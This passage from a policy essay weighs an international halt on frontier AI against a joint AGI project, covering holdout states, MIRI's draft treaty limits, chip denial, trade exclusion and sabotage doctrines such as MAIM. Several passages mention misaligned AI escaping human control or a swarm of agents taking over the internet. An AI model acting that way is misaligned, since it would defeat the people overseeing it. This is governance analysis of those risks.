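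MIRI's researchers accept that other states may stay out for a time, and write that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker". They expect nearly all of these states to join eventually, because most depend on trade with the United States, China or both. In the meantime, members would refuse to sell holdouts AI chips or the equipment to make them, and the chips that holdouts already had would wear out.

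Holdouts could also be tolerated only for a limited time. The draft treaty estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other states, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. The researchers therefore want a ban on research into better training methods as well as controls on chips, so that the amount of compute a small state needs does not keep falling. A joint project would do this research itself. Each method it published, or that a spy stole, would bring forward the date when a state with 1,000 chips became dangerous.

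## Whether a halt has the same weakness

Supporters of a joint project can reply that a halt needs the same states to join. If China will not build AGI with the United States, it may not agree to stop either, and it could then build a dangerous system after the members of the halt had given up their own programmes. The members of a joint project would at least still have a programme.

### What a six-month lead buys

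Unless somebody enforces the rules on the holdout, a project and a halt give their members the same amount of time for safety work. Suppose the members are six months ahead of the holdout and the safety work requires a two-year delay. If they halt, the holdout reaches their present level in six months, and they must then start again or fall behind. If they keep building, they can spend six months on safety work before the holdout catches up. Either way, they do a quarter of the safety work. The MIRI team estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. This is an estimate of the lead, so a project without China would have the same six months.

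A project has more choice than a halt about when to use its lead. A halt that starts today uses up the lead while models are still at today's level. If the dangerous system is still two years away, the members will have no lead over the holdout when they reach it. A project could keep its lead and stop just before the dangerous step. The MIRI team replies that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities, so a project that waits for the right moment may miss it.

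The claim that a failed halt leaves its members with nothing is too strong. Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows why. Suppose that the members leave the race for good and the holdout knows it. The holdout then has no rival, so it takes every precaution and its AI works. The members get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a state minds losing compared with a disaster. If they stay in the race instead, they choose a safety level of D/e and win, so their expected payoff is D/e (or 1, if D/e is larger). A six-month lead makes D 0.25 if the safety delay is two years and 0.05 if it is ten years:

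| Enmity (e) | Members race, safety delay of 2 years | Members race, safety delay of 10 years | Members stop for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

With a two-year safety delay, the members never do better by stopping. With a ten-year delay, they do better by stopping when e is between about 0.05 and about 0.95. If alignment is very hard and losing is bad but bearable, letting a careful rival build AGI alone can be better than racing it.

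This result depends on two things that the members could not easily check. The holdout has to believe that the members have stopped for good, which is doubtful while they still have their chips and staff. It also has to agree with them about the danger. A government that thinks alignment is easy would skip precautions even without a rival, and the members would have stepped aside for the developer most likely to cause a disaster.

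### An exclusive project contains a halt

MAGIC would need as much cooperation from outsiders as a halt would, and MIRI's draft treaty sets the same limit of 10²⁴ operations. A state that wants to train larger models will therefore refuse both. Supporters of an exclusive project can't call it unrealistic to expect every country to stop, because their own plan depends on that too.

A leading coalition asks less of non-members than a halt does. Intelsat for AGI would let them use a thousand times as many operations as MIRI's limit allows. If a frontier state refused even that limit, the coalition would have a competitor but could still serve its purpose.

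Halts also leave room for a joint project later. The MIRI team's possible conditions for ending its halt include a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution, years of success in alignment research, and strong controls on misuse. For these researchers, the choice between a halt and a joint project is partly about which should come first.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits how many operations anyone may use to train a model:

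| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Forbidden above 10²³ operations |

These limits are far below the frontier. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations as the draft would allow, and even training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its low cost, took about four times as many. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train their successors.

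To enforce the limits, members would bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, so an owner who kept that many outside these facilities could hardly break the main limit. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the monitored chips, to check whether the owners were training new models or only running old ones.

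The MIRI team doesn't trust owners to register their chips voluntarily. It expects China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding some. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore look for chips too, using sales records, power consumption and informants. Members would also ban research into better training methods. The team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, and inspectors could interview many of them.

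An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical staff's decisions. If one of them refused to join, the council would have a single member, and the other states would be accepting limits set by one superpower.

Article I of the draft requires members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent non-members from developing superintelligence. Only members may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A member that withdrew would become an outsider, so it would lose the right to its own data centres. The other members would have to enforce that against a state with the chips on its own soil. The MIRI team concedes that a country with working chips might be able to break out quickly, leaving little time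 for others to stop it.

Countries outside the agreement may build superintelligence themselves, and even those that cannot may host a member's secret research or undercut the members' companies. The researchers name these countries as one of the two main threats to the agreement, along with secret projects run by member governments. They also acknowledge that world leaders might one day weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

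A successful outsider would damage a halt much more than it damages nuclear arms control. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same, but the treaty survived. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites these four states as evidence that a similar treaty for AI would fail, and credits American power rather than treaties with preventing more such cases. The MIRI team uses the same four to argue for stronger terms. It considers a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so the agreement it proposes could not survive even one.

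Under the draft, the response to outsiders starts with refusing to sell them chips, then moves to sanctions and then disruption. The MIRI team believes that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring other developers in or suppress their work if both countries were very worried. It makes no such claim for a coalition led by only one of them, so the draft is a plan for every holdout except a frontier state.

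### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", a proposal to change the chips so that they can't train new models. Two of the co-authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* in Nautilus.

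AI chips are used for training, which adjusts a model's weights, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer a question. During the pause, which would last perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can do both and would instead make inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. Holliday says manufacturers could also set these chips to run only approved models.

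The two defended the plan with the economist Barry Eichengreen in an op-ed, published in English by Mint as *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They would gradually retire existing training chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Some of the new chips could have one model's weights built into the hardware. Few customers want such chips now because a better model soon replaces the one in the chip, but that would not be a problem during a pause. The three also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" for training-capable chips, if states cooperate well enough.

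The plan relies on the chip industry's few suppliers, such as ASML, which depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Refined rare earths also come from only a few countries, mainly China. These are good places to control production, but if China were the holdout, it could use its rare earths to put pressure on the members in return.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that nobody may be able to detect a small model trained in secret on one computer. But they argue that to go far beyond a current frontier model such as OpenAI's Astra, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world the whole time that the chips were doing something else.

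That argument is strong against a cheater but weak against a holdout. A state that has openly refused to join doesn't need to convince anybody. China's companies legally owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by the count cited earlier, so China already has enough chips. The pause could stop it from buying more, but it would still have its stock and whatever it could make at home.

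That stock would shrink over time, but it might not become less useful. If half of the chips failed every two years and China could not replace any, 1.16 million would become about 36,000 after ten years. But if training methods became twice as efficient each year, those 36,000 could do what about 37 million chips can do today. The stock would become less capable only if efficiency improved by less than about 40 per cent a year. Past rates of improvement come from a period when many companies were training ever larger models, and a holdout working alone might not match them. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge the difficulty in general terms, saying that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

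The hardwired pause may do more to prevent holdouts than to defeat them. A government that joined could keep the AI services its economy already uses, and even make them cheaper, so it would give up less than under a general ban on AI chips. This would matter more to a government mainly worried about jobs and growth than to one that wants the next generation of models for military reasons.

### Equal restraint and the problem of checking it

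A halt is easier to justify to a reluctant government than an exclusive project, because members of an exclusive project ask outsiders to give up something that they continue to do themselves. Chinese leaders could more easily tell their companies to stop because American companies had stopped than tell them to stop so that a project run largely by Americans could continue.

However, the same rule can affect two states very differently. A halt would keep Chinese laboratories some months behind American ones, and leaders in Beijing who expect to catch up would see that as a loss. Washington might see a loss too. The MIRI team lists giving up the US technological lead as a drawback of its agreement, since American companies could no longer extend it. A halt also offers less in return. Its members can share security and access to existing AI, whereas a project can promise new medicines, profits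 and votes.

A halt should also be easier to check, because any large training run anywhere is a violation. A joint project allows large runs at its own site, and its staff could take weights, methods or chips from there to a secret programme. Inspectors would have to watch what left the site as well as what happened elsewhere.

The difference is smaller than it first appears, because outside the permitted site inspectors would look for the same thing under both arrangements. MIRI's halt also allows medium-sized training runs and large data centres for inference, so its inspectors would still have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Inference-only chips would make that easier if they worked as intended. A project would have one advantage, since it could employ the researchers who knew how to build frontier models. A halt would leave many of them without the work they trained for,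 and a holdout could offer it to them.

Inspections don't help much with a declared holdout, which has not agreed to them under either a halt or a joint project. Inspections matter for trust among the members. If members also suspect one another of cheating, they will be less willing to keep to the rules while a holdout goes ahead.

### Fear, profit and copying

Outsiders have less to fear from a halt than from a project, because the members of a halt would not be gaining overwhelming power over them. Most outsiders would benefit from the safety without contributing to it, as Portugal would in Barrett's example.

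A frontier state could benefit in a more dangerous way, by overtaking the members while they paused. A halt removes one reason to race, fear of the members, but adds another, the chance to pass them. Which matters more depends on why the state stayed outside. If China mainly feared American domination, a halt by the United States would remove much of the reason for a crash programme. But if Chinese leaders wanted to lead, the halt would be their best opportunity.

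Outsiders might also fear a halt, depending on how it treated them. MIRI's draft would deny non-members advanced chips and let members disrupt their work. That might look to an outsider much like a coalition trying to keep AI for itself. Chinese officials and newspapers were suspicious even of the mild slowdown that American companies proposed in September 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

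A halt has a clearer advantage in that it gives holdouts less to copy. A joint project keeps producing better models and methods, which a holdout can steal or imitate. Under a halt, a holdout soon catches up with the members' existing work and must then make its own discoveries.

Suppose that AGI is one year of work beyond the members' present level. The holdout is six months behind and can copy as fast as the members discover, but it makes its own discoveries at half that speed. If the members build at full speed, they have AGI after a year and the holdout has it after a year and a half. If they halt, the holdout reaches their present level after six months and AGI two years later, so the first AGI arrives after two and a half years instead of one. In that time, the members could do all the research that a two-year safety delay requires, and they could publish the results in the hope that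 the holdout would use them.

In this example, a halt with a frontier holdout gives the world eighteen extra months, so it has some value even if it eventually fails. But the members would lose their lead after six months, and a government that cared mainly about who finished first would consider the halt a failure from then on.

The size of the effect depends on how much the holdout relies on copying. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites reporting by Fortune that Chinese laboratories have found their own ways to reduce the computation that models need, because they have had to work with fewer chips. A holdout could also steal the weights of the best models that existed when the halt began and use them to speed up its own research, so the members would have to protect those weights for as long as the halt lasted.

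### What the members keep if the agreement collapses

If a frontier state left a joint project or overtook it, the remaining members would still have their models, their staff and whatever they had learned about safety. If the same happened during a halt, their newest models would date from when the halt began. Under the hardwired pause, they might also lack the chips to train new models, because they would have retired those chips.

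The same comparison looks different if the main fear is a disaster. If a joint project breaks up, several states are left with people who know how to build something close to AGI, and perhaps with copies of the weights. Each could then start its own programme. A halt that breaks up leaves every state further from AGI than it would have been without the halt, and those states could still agree on something else.

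Members of a halt also have to choose between being able to recover quickly and keeping others from breaking out quickly. MIRI's draft lets states keep their AI chips under supervision. If the agreement failed, the members could train again almost at once, but so could the state that broke it. The MIRI team estimates that if states destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Destroying them would give the other members much more time to respond to a breakout, but it would also make a frontier state that had never joined, and so kept its own, far stronger than everyone else.

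For this reason, members should not give up their chips while a frontier state stays outside. They could start with a reversible halt and retire the training chips only once every frontier state has joined. A reversible halt would be safer for them, but it would do less to convince the holdout that it had no rival.

### How long each would have to last

A halt must last until people know how to align the systems it forbids. The MIRI team thinks this could take decades, and writes that even a five-year pause might not be enough. A project might need less time if its AGI worked and could then help defend the world against careless developers. But an exclusive project would also have to keep everyone else from building AGI in the meantime, and possibly afterwards.

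The longer an agreement runs, the more likely it is to lose a member. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a capable state leaves, the agreement has a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years, a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten and a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. The yearly risk might also rise, since better training methods would bring AGI within reach of more states.

The project has a shorter task only if building more capable systems helps to align them. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, gives some reason to think it might. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or seriously deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study. He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine for learning how to build AI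 well and what can go wrong.

His remark can support either side. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, the models of 2026 may be too weak to reveal the faults of a superintelligence, and a halt would cut safety research short. But if today's models are a gold mine, researchers could work on them for years without needing better ones.

Some AI companies hope that future systems will do much of the alignment research themselves, which would be a reason to keep building. The MIRI team doubts that this will work. Early AGI systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. If the team is right, a project would reach the dangerous stage without finishing its safety work any sooner than researchers would during a halt.

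### Slowing down without losing the lead

The MIRI team considers a halt the only acceptable way to deal with the risk that people lose control of AI. It won't accept even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, and doesn't think a joint project or a cautious leader would know how to align a superintelligence. On this view, members who were overtaken during a failed halt would have lost less than members who caused the disaster themselves, but everyone would still be in danger. The team therefore puts most of its effort into making the halt universal.

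Others think being overtaken is the greater danger. In a paper that describes two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task now is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. In the race model, this view corresponds to a high e, where stopping leaves the members with almost nothing. Anthropic also sells AI and would lose a great deal of business in a halt.

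Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he argues that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models would become military domination, which also takes factories, energy and engineers. He also finds it inconsistent to warn that AI may escape human control and then assume that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. If a rushed system would escape whoever built it, the state that finished first would gain nothing.

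Amodei wants to slow down without stopping. His essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, so that they can check its safety work from inside. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts how competitors may coordinate.
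3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it for alignment. But he would let democracies slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones. The companies' lead would then limit safety work, just as a joint project's lead over a holdout would.

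The seven-month lead that Finke estimates is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and that this advantage is worth one to two years. But that is an estimate of how long China would need to match American compute, and Chinese models can trail American ones by less.

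Kumari reports that Amodei also wants to widen the lead through tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines, an end to smuggling and remote access, and better protection of model weights. Amodei believes these measures could increase the lead over the next three to five years. Yet in the same essay he worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. If both estimates are right, most of the increase would come after the danger had begun.

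Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, similarly argue that extending the lead would allow more time to manage risks and strengthen the United States in negotiations. They also want the government to speed up work on tools for verifying AI agreements, so that states that distrust each other could still reach them. But they aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. Bauschard, like Schmidt, warns that a large American lead could provoke Beijing, which might act against Taiwan or American AI companies before the lead became permanent.

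According to Kumari, Amodei thinks a broad agreement with China to slow AI development would be much harder than narrow ones, because each side would have an enormous incentive to break it. He would accept an agreement that the parties could verify well, or one limited enough that breaking it wouldn't give either side a decisive military advantage. Examples are a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI, shared tests for severe risks, and perhaps a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. A halt would be the opposite of a limited agreement, since a state that broke it could gain the most.

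Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He proposed American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wanted the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reported that President Trump had answered the first essay by insisting that the United States must keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China.

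Amodei and the MIRI team disagree more about alignment than about how races work. Both think that a country that slows down for longer than its lead will be overtaken. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The MIRI team already believes that developers are not on course to do so. If Anthropic changed its mind and stopped alone, it would face the same problem as a state that halted alone, though its nearest competitors are American companies, which are probably closer behind it than China is.

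## Ways to bring a holdout in or hold it back

If a capable state declines to join, the members of a joint project or a halt can offer it benefits, restrict its trade, refuse to sell it chips, or sabotage and attack its data centres. They could keep up the milder measures for years. The harsher ones might stop a frontier state sooner, but they could also start a war.

### Rewards for good standing

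MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought would reward countries in good standing with, among other things, 10 per cent of the equity, half divided equally among them and half in proportion to population.

China has about 17 per cent of the world's people, so it would get about 0.9 per cent of the equity if every country qualified. Portugal would get about 0.03 per cent, which is five times as much per person. Portugal would also give up very little by joining, because it has no frontier programme to close, while China would have to stop one of the two strongest in the world.

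The offer has other drawbacks for a frontier state. Only members may buy frontier chips, so a non-member in good standing would depend on its own chips and on paid access to models run on the project's computers. The founders alone would have enough votes to decide who is in good standing, so a state could close its programme and then lose the benefits. It would also have to show that it had trained no forbidden models, which means accepting inspections much like those that may have deterred it from joining.

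MacAskill gives the United States a majority of the equity because he thinks the plan would not be feasible otherwise. If one frontier state would not join without a majority, the other is unlikely to give up its own project for less than 1 per cent of the equity.

### Shares in place of control

A larger stake might be more persuasive. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to investors worldwide. In one version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", encourages rival governments to buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country.

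Bostrom would rather let foreigners buy shares in a US AGI company than create a new international organisation, because investors already trust property law and companies can start at once. The United States would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Some of the company's data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if Washington broke its word. Chinese officials and business leaders who owned shares would also have a personal reason to want the company to succeed.

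A state could own a fifth of the company but have far less than a fifth of the votes. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and would consider reserving the two classes with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 1 per cent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, a state holding 20 per cent of the shares, all of them one-vote shares, would have less than 2 per cent of the votes.

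Even without votes, a stake could make a race less dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a stake lowers enmity (e) because the loser gets part of the prize. Suppose a holdout with no stake has an e of 1, and a 20 per cent stake lowers this to 0.8. If the project has a six-month lead and needs a two-year safety delay, the chance of a safe AGI rises from 25 to 31 per cent. With the 0.9 per cent stake that MacAskill's plan would give China, the chance stays at about 25 per cent.

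This calculation assumes that the holdout mainly wants money. A government that fears domination would gain little from dividends if the winner could later cancel them. Bostrom accepts that foreign shareholding is "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals give up their own AGI programmes. They would worry that Washington might restrict sales of the best systems. He thinks shares might still make rivals hurry less, and could persuade them to stop if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe. But in that case a government would already have a strong reason to stop, and the shares would only reduce what it lost by stopping.

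A halt would produce no future profits to share, so the MIRI Technical Governance Team would offer members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and give poorer countries technical help and a discount on the costs. These benefits are smaller, but a government can check that they exist before it signs, and it does not have to trust that a group of states with superintelligence will keep its promises.

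### Excluding a holdout from trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty to restrict trade with outsiders. From 1990 its parties could not import the main chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, so a company could not move to a country outside the treaty and sell its products back to members. Non-parties could avoid these restrictions by showing that they kept to the same limits, much like MacAskill's idea of good standing.

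Every state then in the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009. It is hard to tell how much of this came from its restrictions on trade with non-members, because poorer countries also had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed on the fund. Companies were also developing substitutes for the banned chemicals. AGI has no obvious substitute, and governments may think it would let them dominate their rivals, which none thought about refrigerants.

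The economist William Nordhaus modelled a more general version in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club set a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not making them caused much pollution. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried tariffs of up to 10 per cent:

| Carbon price per ton | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
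| $25 | A tariff of about 2 per cent brings in every region |
| $50 | A tariff of about 5 per cent brings in most regions |
| $100 | Even a 10 per cent tariff cannot bring in every region |

Without any tariff, the club fell apart. Small penalties worked well when joining was cheap, but less well as the cost of joining rose. Nordhaus also assumed that governments would change trade law to prevent outsiders from retaliating, a change that a country like China would be unlikely to accept.

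A club's tariffs draw in outsiders only once it has enough members. In Barrett's example of ten states, a state that joins loses 2.5 and gains 1, which leaves it 1.5 worse off. If each member's tariff makes an outsider lose 0.2, a state outside a club of three loses 0.6, so nobody else joins. With eight members, an outsider loses 1.6, so the last two states join. In practice, the size of the members' markets matters more than their number, so a club that included the United States, the European Union and Japan could start with few members.

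The proposals for AI are narrower than Nordhaus's tariff. MacAskill would exclude states that are not in good standing from AI-related trade only, and the MIRI team suggests banning imports of AI services from non-parties. Losing this trade could seriously hurt a state that wants to sell AI to the world, but it would be a smaller threat to a government that mainly wants AI for its own army and factories.

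Over time, excluding holdouts from trade probably works better for a joint project than for a halt. A successful project would have the best AI products, and holdouts would lose more each year by doing without them. Under a halt, members' products would stay the same while a racing holdout's improved. Hospitals and companies in member states would increasingly want the holdout's products, and their governments would find the trade ban harder to defend.

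### Denying chips

Refusing to sell chips is more direct than a tariff, because a state can't train a frontier model without them. A few governments can stop most of the supply, because it comes from the small number of suppliers described earlier. The United States has used this measure against China for several years, but Chinese companies still get many chips by smuggling or renting them.

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule meant to stop companies in restricted countries from renting the computing power of advanced chips held elsewhere (BIS, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in a restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance",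 a measure of computing power used in export law. The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share their work.

TechCrunch calculated that twelve million units is the peak computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the method used earlier, 750 chips would need about 53 years to repeat the training run for Grok 4. A Chinese company could rent that many in each of several unconnected data centres and use them to serve customers or run small experiments. If it linked the data centres for one large training run, the chips would be counted together and exceed the limit.

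The rule gives operators that already serve such companies above the limit 90 days to get a licence, and it exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will judge applications case by case. The Commerce Department also threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Some host countries may respond to such pressure. Malaysia's trade minister said in the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

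Even perfect enforcement would only slow China. By the earlier estimates, a training run the size of Grok 4's on a tenth of China's chips would take about 11 weeks without rented chips, instead of 7 with them.

Whether a state makes its own chips matters more than any of these details. If half of a state's remaining chips fail every two years, a small state without chip factories would have almost none left after fifteen years. At that rate, China could maintain its stock of 1.16 million legally owned H100-equivalents by making about 340,000 a year. If it made only a third as many, its stock would level off at about a third of its present size. Chip denial can therefore remove a small holdout from the race, but a holdout that makes its own chips stays in the race with less compute.

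Delaying a holdout by denying it chips may be enough for a leading coalition, because each month of delay adds to the coalition's lead and gives it more time for safety work. A halt needs chip denial to work for much longer, possibly decades, while better training methods reduce the number of chips a holdout needs. The halt in MIRI's draft would ban research into more efficient chips, because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. But a holdout could continue that research, and its chips could catch up with the members' chips.

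If the United States were the holdout, its allies would control the supply of chip-making equipment. MacAskill suggests that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could threaten to withhold it from American companies or sell it to China instead. They could also ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. He concedes that such threats are far from likely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that someone else is about to build AGI. His plan would require much less of Washington than a full halt would, so he thinks the threats might not need to be very credible.

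### Denying people and knowledge

A holdout that can't buy chips may still hire people who know how to use them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from a MIRI team, would bar members from funding, hosting, teaching or supplying anyone who does forbidden research, wherever that person works. The team wants researchers who move to a holdout to know that they risk arrest. The proposal would also pay former AI developers to do safer work.

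The draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills to other states. A similar program for AI would involve relatively few people. The MIRI team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, a few hundred of them critical to frontier development.

These rules matter more under a halt than under a joint project, because a halt would leave many of these researchers without work. Under either arrangement, the rules can't affect the people a frontier holdout already employs. China's own researchers don't need to move, and if the United States stayed out, many of the best researchers would already be there.

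### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage could reach them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will threaten to disable one another's most dangerous AI projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

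1. A state that alone had superintelligence could quickly invent weapons that no rival could match, and might even make its rivals' nuclear forces useless.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the technology peacefully.
3. Frontier AI depends on large data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, on companies with weak security, and on a fragile supply of chips. Other states can therefore disrupt it.
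4. Each state will threaten to sabotage a project that seems about to succeed, so no state will dare to try.

The clearest proposed trigger for sabotage is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to bombing a data centre. Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage would come before the feared attack, and it could deter a government even if nobody knew who had done it.

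If MAIM worked as intended, nobody would build superintelligence, so the result would in effect be a halt without a treaty. *Against racing to AGI* expects mutual deterrence to slow both sides down, whereas racing speeds both up. Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as a route to a formal agreement, because fear of sabotage could give governments the strong reason they need to build systems for checking one another's data centres.

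### MIRI's protective actions

The MIRI team puts a similar threat into its treaty. Article XII lets members act against anyone, member or not, if there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they must try milder measures before they use force. The draft cites precedents for most of the steps:

| Step | Measures | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council | UN sanctions on Iran |
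| Cyber operations | Sabotage of AI development through computer networks | Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010 |
| Seizure | Taking or disabling AI chips | UN-supervised destruction of Iraq's weapons after 1991 |
| Military force | Strikes on data centres and other AI facilities | The bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 |

A state that uses force must publish its reasons, name its targets and say when it will stop. It may not take territory or try to change the government. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, and other members agree not to treat a proper one as aggression.

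These limits could reassure members, but a holdout has not agreed to any of them. It could treat a strike on its data centre as an ordinary act of war and respond in kind. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when other states attacked them. The precedents also suggest that sabotage delays a programme rather than ending it, since Israel and the United States still bombed Iran's nuclear programme fifteen years after Stuxnet.

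### The joint project as a target

MacAskill mentions that some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States tried to build AGI alone. A holdout that fears domination can use the same means against a joint project, and China might see little difference between a US-led coalition and the United States acting alone. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it could neither catch up nor disrupt its rivals.

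Intelsat for AGI would be easy to find. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding states. Spreading the data centres over several countries would make the project harder to destroy and force an attacker to fight more than one country. It would also put some data centres within reach of attackers who could not easily strike the American mainland.

The project's members need strong security to stop a holdout from stealing the model weights. But Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Some measures, such as burying a data centre, protect against bombs but do little against theft. Others, such as keeping intruders out of the computer network, prevent both theft and sabotage, so the project could not use them against theft without also guarding against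 sabotage.

A halt gives outsiders less reason to attack, since its members' data centres would only run existing models under inspection. A holdout might still want to destroy the data centres to stop members from resuming development, but it would not face the deadline that a project close to superintelligence creates.

The project could reduce the danger by letting outsiders see what it was doing and by promising not to hand AI research over entirely to AI systems. Bostrom argues that a foreign state with shares in an AGI company has less reason to attempt desperate sabotage, and a stake in a joint project might have the same effect.

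### Detection, escalation and dispersed computing

Critics of MAIM doubt that states would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that chips and data centres are visible, but do not by themselves show how close a rival is to superintelligence. Two states could have similar data centres while one had found a much better training method. A government that saw only the buildings might attack too late, or attack a project years from success. David Abecassis of the MIRI team adds that intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to react.

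Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursion taking months to years, and that if it proved faster, states could agree on earlier triggers with more margin. They also recommend AI-assisted inspections and technology that shows where chips are. But a holdout has not agreed to inspections. The inspections at 24 hours' notice in MIRI's draft treaty would apply only to members, so members would have to watch a holdout with satellites, spies and defectors.

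Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues warn of escalation, since a government might attack on the basis of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that agreed steps and constant communication would reduce it. This is a fair answer if a race is already under way, but a joint project that openly plans to build superintelligence may create the danger the threats are supposed to manage.

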